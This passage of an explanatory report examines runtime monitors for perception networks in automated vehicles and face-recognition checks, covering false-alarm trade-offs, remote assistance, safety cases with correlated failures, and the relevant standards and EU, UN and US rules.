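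False alarms therefore have a safety cost. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) observes that a network is safe, though useless, if its monitor rejects every input. That works for a machine that is safe when switched off, but a car that rejects every frame on a motorway is a hazard. Suppose that a stop after a real alarm prevents harm B on average, that a needless stop causes harm C, and that a share p of alarms are real. Stopping at every alarm reduces harm only if

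p × B > (1 − p) × C

At 95% recall, 18% of the lidar monitor TRIM's alarms were real, so B would have to be at least 4.6 times C. If only one missed road user in ten is dangerous, B would have to be more than 50 times C. Stopping in a car park might meet that condition, but stopping in the fast lane probably would not. The car's response to the same alarm should therefore depend on where it is. Needlessly slowing down, leaving a larger gap or giving more weight to another sensor does much less harm than a needless emergency stop, so a car can do any of these on weaker evidence.

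Kröger and Brettin also conclude that if stopping on a certain road would leave the car in an unacceptable position, perhaps its operational design domain should exclude that road, even if the car can handle it when everything works.

### Remote assistance

Under the EU rules that Kröger and Brettin describe, a fully automated vehicle that has stopped in a minimal-risk condition may leave it only after the vehicle's own checks, a person, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. In Germany, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and can suggest a different one.

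Remote operation is difficult because the operator may have had little to do for hours and then has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly, often from the same sensors that caused the problem. If the radio connection fails while the car is moving slowly towards the hard shoulder, the car may end up in a worse place than before. Operators also make mistakes when the connection is good. In Austin, for example, a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

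Remote staff also cannot respond quickly enough to a failure that affects a whole fleet. If 100 cars stop at once and five operators need three minutes for each, the last passenger waits almost an hour. In Wuhan, one passenger saw a message on a screen saying that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone.

Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal-risk manoeuvre in private cars and worked through five of them with a small group of experts. In most of these cases the car could stop as intended, but in some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. They also found that regulations and standards contain little about what should happen after the stop. Their analysis includes no probabilities, so it does not show how often an operator would face these situations.

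### The Dependability Cage

A car could avoid many stops by switching to a simpler way of perceiving the road. *Connected Dependability Cage*, which compares several perception networks, also includes a fallback with no neural network. Its software groups neighbouring lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, using rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. A second monitor is meant to trigger the switch when it detects an unfamiliar scene in the camera image. The car could then continue slowly or make a controlled stop.

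The researchers, at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test they attached a picture of a car to a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle, and their disagreement triggered an emergency stop. The design calls for a majority vote, which two networks cannot produce when they disagree, so the test showed only that the monitor could detect the conflict.

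In the second test, a person lay in the car's path. The other monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the developers retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The test shows how an alarm can supply training data, though the developers tried the retrained network on much the same scene.

The researchers call their vehicle testing extensive but their evaluation qualitative. They give no recall or false-alarm rate, and they tested each monitor separately. They did not validate the automatic switch to the fallback, which would let the car keep driving. The trial therefore supports the idea that an alarm can stop a slow car in a car park, but it does not show whether the complete system would make a car safer in traffic.

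### What an identity check can do

A face check has four main responses to a doubtful result: take another picture, ask for different proof, call a person, or refuse.

Taking a second picture takes the user a few seconds. If 1% of genuine users fail each attempt and the failures are independent, only 0.01% fail twice. In practice, someone whose face is badly lit the first time will probably fail again unless the light or camera angle changes. Impostors also get another try. With a false match rate of one in 10,000, two independent attempts raise an impostor's chance of being accepted to about one in 5,000, which is why systems limit attempts.

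A second factor is another kind of proof, such as a passcode or a security key. If the system always requires both the face scan and the second factor, a false match alone does not let an impostor in. If the passcode is only a fallback for a failed face scan, an attacker can choose whichever is easier to defeat. A second factor is less convenient for users, who may be locked out if they lose the key, and the operator has to pay for support and account recovery.

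Human review takes up officers' time and makes travellers wait. If a border monitor flagged 3,000 genuine travellers, as in the earlier example with SelfChecker's error rates, checking them for two minutes each would take 100 hours. Officers can also be wrong. White, Kemp and colleagues found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014) that when Australian passport officers were shown a photograph of the wrong person, they accepted it 14% of the time. But an officer at a border can also ask questions and examine the passport, which gives more independent evidence than comparing the same two faces again.

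Refusing access is the safest response for the operator because it stops an impostor without further work. Nearly all the harm falls on genuine users who are refused, and it may be trivial at an office door but severe for somebody who needs unemployment benefits. An operator who counts only prevented fraud will therefore tend to set the alarm too strictly.

### From a monitor to a safety case

Before a company relies on a monitor, it should be able to explain why the whole arrangement is safe enough. Zhao and colleagues define a safety case as a comprehensive, defensible and valid justification that a system is safe for a given use in a defined environment. It has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For a pedestrian detector with a monitor, a simplified version might be:

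- **Claim:** the car fails to respond to a pedestrian in fewer than one in 50,000 encounters.
- **Argument:** this happens only if the detector misses the person and the monitor or the fallback also fails.
- **Evidence:** test results for the detector, the monitor and the fallback, including how they perform together.

High recall is only part of the safety argument, because alarms must also come early enough and the fallback must work. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of the detector's misses, 90% of those alarms come early enough, and the fallback then works in 95% of cases. The monitor and fallback together prevent 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%, of the failures.

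The argument depends most heavily on the assumption that the network and monitor do not fail together. In an invented example, a camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a lidar monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one pedestrian in 100,000, and the claim holds.

Zhao and colleagues warn that both parts of a redundant system are likely to fail on a "hard" case. Suppose that 1% of encounters are hard, for example because of heavy rain.

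| Encounters | Share | Network misses | Monitor misses | Both miss, per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 8% | 60% | 48 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.02% | 0.4% | Less than 0.1 |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 48 |

The network and the monitor have the same overall miss rates as before, but they now fail together 48 times as often, about once in 2,100 encounters. The claim is therefore false, and testing the two components separately would not reveal this. Testers have to collect the network's actual misses and run the monitor on those. If the monitor catches all of 30 independent misses, the rule of three supports only a claim that it fails on fewer than 10% of the network's misses. With a network miss rate of one in 1,000, that limits the claim to fewer than one joint failure in 10,000 encounters, which is still too weak for this safety case.

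A safety layer and an obstacle detector can fail together if they share a component. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guarantee no longer holds if the safety layer uses the output of a component that also feeds the obstacle detector. They allow the safety layer to use lane detection because its output does not feed the obstacle detector. However, one network produces both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same sensor data, so heavy rain could degrade both, and their errors may not be statistically independent even though the data paths are separate.

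Extra sensors have similar limits. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), redundancy may fail when software freezes or delays data before the sensors' results are combined, or when a calibration error shifts positions while every sensor appears healthy. Kröger and Brettin cite nuclear power, where engineers could not achieve extremely low failure rates just by adding identical backup units. They needed backups of different designs, such as different diesel engines for emergency power.

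*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists reasons an argument about a monitor might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. These defeaters include too little diversity between the sensor and the monitor, and a monitor that becomes outdated as sensors wear or surroundings change. Hodge and colleagues therefore want a safety case to include evidence that the system will stay safe after deployment. Failure-free operation can add to that evidence through conservative Bayesian inference.

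### What the standards require

For vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a detector failing to recognise a person lying on the road. Manufacturers who follow it search for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and watch for new problems in the field. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) found that an earlier version of the standard set no strict criteria for out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial examples or uncertainty. The full standard of 2022 still mainly sets out a process and does not require any particular monitor or recall figure.

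ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training data, testing, the assurance argument and measures during operation. A runtime monitor is one possible safety measure. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, along with indicators that would show if a claim in the safety case had become false in use. It does not set a pass mark for driving performance.

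The main biometric standards also leave others to set the pass mark. ISO/IEC 19795 specifies how to test and report error rates such as FMR and FNMR. ISO/IEC 30107 does the same for presentation attacks, with separate results for each type of attack. It does not cover video injected into the data stream after the camera.

NIST SP 800-63-4, the 2025 guidance for online identity in US federal services, requires biometric login systems to have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and to limit consecutive failed attempts. For login, a biometric may be used only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key. For remote identity checks, the guidance adds controls against injected video and deepfakes. These safeguards apply during use, but none depends on monitoring the recognition network's activations.

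### What the law requires

The EU AI Act classes remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition by police, as high-risk. It exempts systems whose only purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be, so the Act's high-risk rules normally don't apply to a phone unlock or a bank's selfie check.

Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions. The system must record events automatically. For remote identification, the log must include when the system was used, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance and report serious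 incidents.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the biometric uses described here, and the later one to AI in certain regulated products.

Most of the Act's direct duties do not apply to cars, because cars have their own approval laws. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The EU regulation for fully automated vehicles already requires the car to detect technical faults and the limits of its operating domain, and to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

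UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply, covers automated lane keeping with a driver who can take over. The system must detect failures and the limits of its abilities, prompt the driver to take control, and begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. The UN vehicle forum had planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service.

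The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which tests how well an automated system drives. Kröger and Brettin describe the federal approach to automated driving as voluntary self-assessment. Companies must still report certain crashes and recall cars with safety defects, and states such as California require permits for driverless services.

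Monitoring after sale and monitoring during use are separate duties:

| Rules | After sale | While the system is running |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Analyse performance, report serious incidents | Keep logs; normally have two people confirm a match |
| UN Regulation 157 | Monitor and report safety incidents | Detect faults and limits, request a takeover, perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre |
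| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Report on safety in service | Detect faults and limits, perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, check before moving again |
| US federal rules | Report certain crashes, recall defects | No specific monitor for automated driving |

A log helps investigators after a wrongful arrest, but nobody has to read it before the police act. The vehicle rules come closer to runtime monitoring because the car must react while it is driving. But manufacturers can choose how to detect a fault or operating limit, for example with sensor checks, weather data or a separate safety controller. None of these rules requires checking whether each inference is correct.
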